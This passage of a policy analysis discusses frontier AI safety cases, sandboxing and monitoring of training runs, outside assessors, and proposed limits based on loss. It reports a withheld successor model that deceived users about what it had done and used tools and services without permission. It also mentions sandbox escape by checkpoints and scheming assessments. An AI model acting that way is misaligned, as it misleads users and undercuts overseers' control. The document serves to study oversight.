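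These results support a safeguard argument, but they don't show that the protections are complete. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that about one request in twelve got through that layer, so the argument depends on the classifiers and monitoring behind it. OpenAI was still running a new round of red-teaming when it published the figures.

### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines on what the safety documentation for a frontier reinforcement learning run should contain. The fullest summary is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The documentation covers three subjects:

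- Alignment training: the developer looks for flaws in its data, tasks and graders that could reward bad behaviour. It also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes how it behaves.
- Containment: the developer isolates the model and the systems around it, keeps attacking its own defences to find weaknesses, and stores records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitoring: the developer watches for misaligned actions as they happen. If staff do not respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

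A member of another team then writes a dissent, in which they look for weaknesses in the argument and independently estimate the risk. The training team has to respond. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The company has to be ready to pause every run that depends on the safety case if someone later finds a problem that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw.

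These guidelines contain no inability branch. Under them, every frontier reinforcement learning run needs evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring, whatever the model's forecast capabilities, which amounts to setting the cut-off at zero. A forecast still helps the developer decide how strong the safeguards have to be, because a sandbox that contains the current model may fail to contain the one the run produces. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends attacking its sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier training runs to find gaps. The finished model may be better at escaping than any of these checkpoints, so the developer has to estimate how much better it could be.

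The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or customer use of a model. In November, OpenAI said it relies on different protections at each stage. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. As a model gets wider access, its alignment and the controls built into the product matter more. A developer therefore can't simply reuse a training run's safety case for release.

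Thezvi supports the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. One of his worries is that they rely on listing risks, and a list can omit an important one. He wants more people, including the board, to have a veto, and he would count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. OpenAI concedes part of the objection, noting that each new level of capability brings complexity that aviation and nuclear power do not face in the same way.

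Outside review could address some of this. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. It will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Thezvi thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

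### Limits based on loss

OpenAI's next proposal would base the duty to have safeguards on a quantity that developers can predict comparatively well. When Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss series on 22 November, he also proposed common limits for the industry. Developers would commit to "not crossing" them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, one such milestone could be a successor to today's monitors of chain-of-thought reasoning. More limits would eventually follow the first.

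In a later statement, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold. It favoured basing the thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. It wanted the requirements at the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how reliably people and automated monitors can detect unsafe behaviour, because it said models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

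An industry-wide limit on loss would make a developer's forecast much simpler. Suppose the limit were 0.70, and the developer's scaling law predicted a loss of 0.72 with a standard error of 0.02. The chance of the loss falling below the limit would be about 16%, and the developer could calculate it without predicting a test score or judging which score is dangerous. The developer could also lower that chance by planning a smaller run. However, the people who set the limit would still have to decide which loss is dangerous, and by Pachocki's account nobody had known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

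The most serious objection is that the measure covers only pretraining. At a fixed loss, the capabilities of open-weight models have been growing about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, so a limit that was strict enough one year could be too loose the next. Developers below the limit would also have an incentive to spend more on post-training. This is presumably why OpenAI wants other evaluations alongside perplexity, but using them would again require forecasting scores.

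Even if companies agreed on a common test set and a per-byte measure, a developer might be able to stay above the limit by training on less text of the kind in the test. If the test contained only code, for example, a model could get better at biology with little change in its measured loss. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports another objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, who point out that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This objection matters more for customers than for setting a safety limit, since a model can be dangerous while making factual mistakes.

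The proposal also lacks the details needed to enforce it. Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or give a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how it would be measured or who would verify it. InfoCom adds that OpenAI did not say how the limits would be enforced or what role governments might have.

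Even so, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, as thezvi reports. One of her colleagues, writing in a personal capacity, thought it much better than a limit on compute alone, because a large part of the expected acceleration in AI research would come from using compute more efficiently. Thezvi also notes that Anthropic prefers capability evaluations but has not named a specific alternative. Such evaluations measure something closer to the harm, but a developer can run them only once it has a model. With a limit on loss, it could get a warning before training starts.

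### A model withheld for its behaviour

In late September 2026, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cancelled the release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview that thezvi quotes, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had got worse in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. These reasons for cancelling the release had little to do with a capability threshold.

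An exact forecast of GPT-6.1 Astra's hacking scores would not have predicted this. A limit on pretraining loss would not have caught it either, because loss is a property of the base model. OpenAI hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning and for later GPT-6 models, so an acceptable model and an unacceptable one could have the same loss. GPT-6 Astra had been OpenAI's most aligned model by the company's own tests, and its successor's results show that alignment can get worse from one version to the next.

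Earlier that summer, OpenAI staff had observed new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured these failures. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. The model's persistence was useful for difficult problems but also gave it more opportunities to do something unwanted.

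A developer therefore has to allow for the possibility that it prepares the right safety argument and the argument still fails. If f is the chance of failure, and failure costs as much as being unprepared, the condition for preparing becomes

p > c/((1 − f) × d)

With losses of one and six months and a 25% chance that the safeguards will fail, the cut-off rises from 17% to 22%. The developer with a 23% chance of crossing the threshold is barely above the cut-off and should still prepare, but it should expect to hold the model back anyway in a quarter of the cases where it needs the safeguard argument. The higher cut-off is a poor reason to start the run unprepared. Where the harm could be severe, a substantial chance that the safeguards will fail is a stronger reason to shrink or postpone the run.
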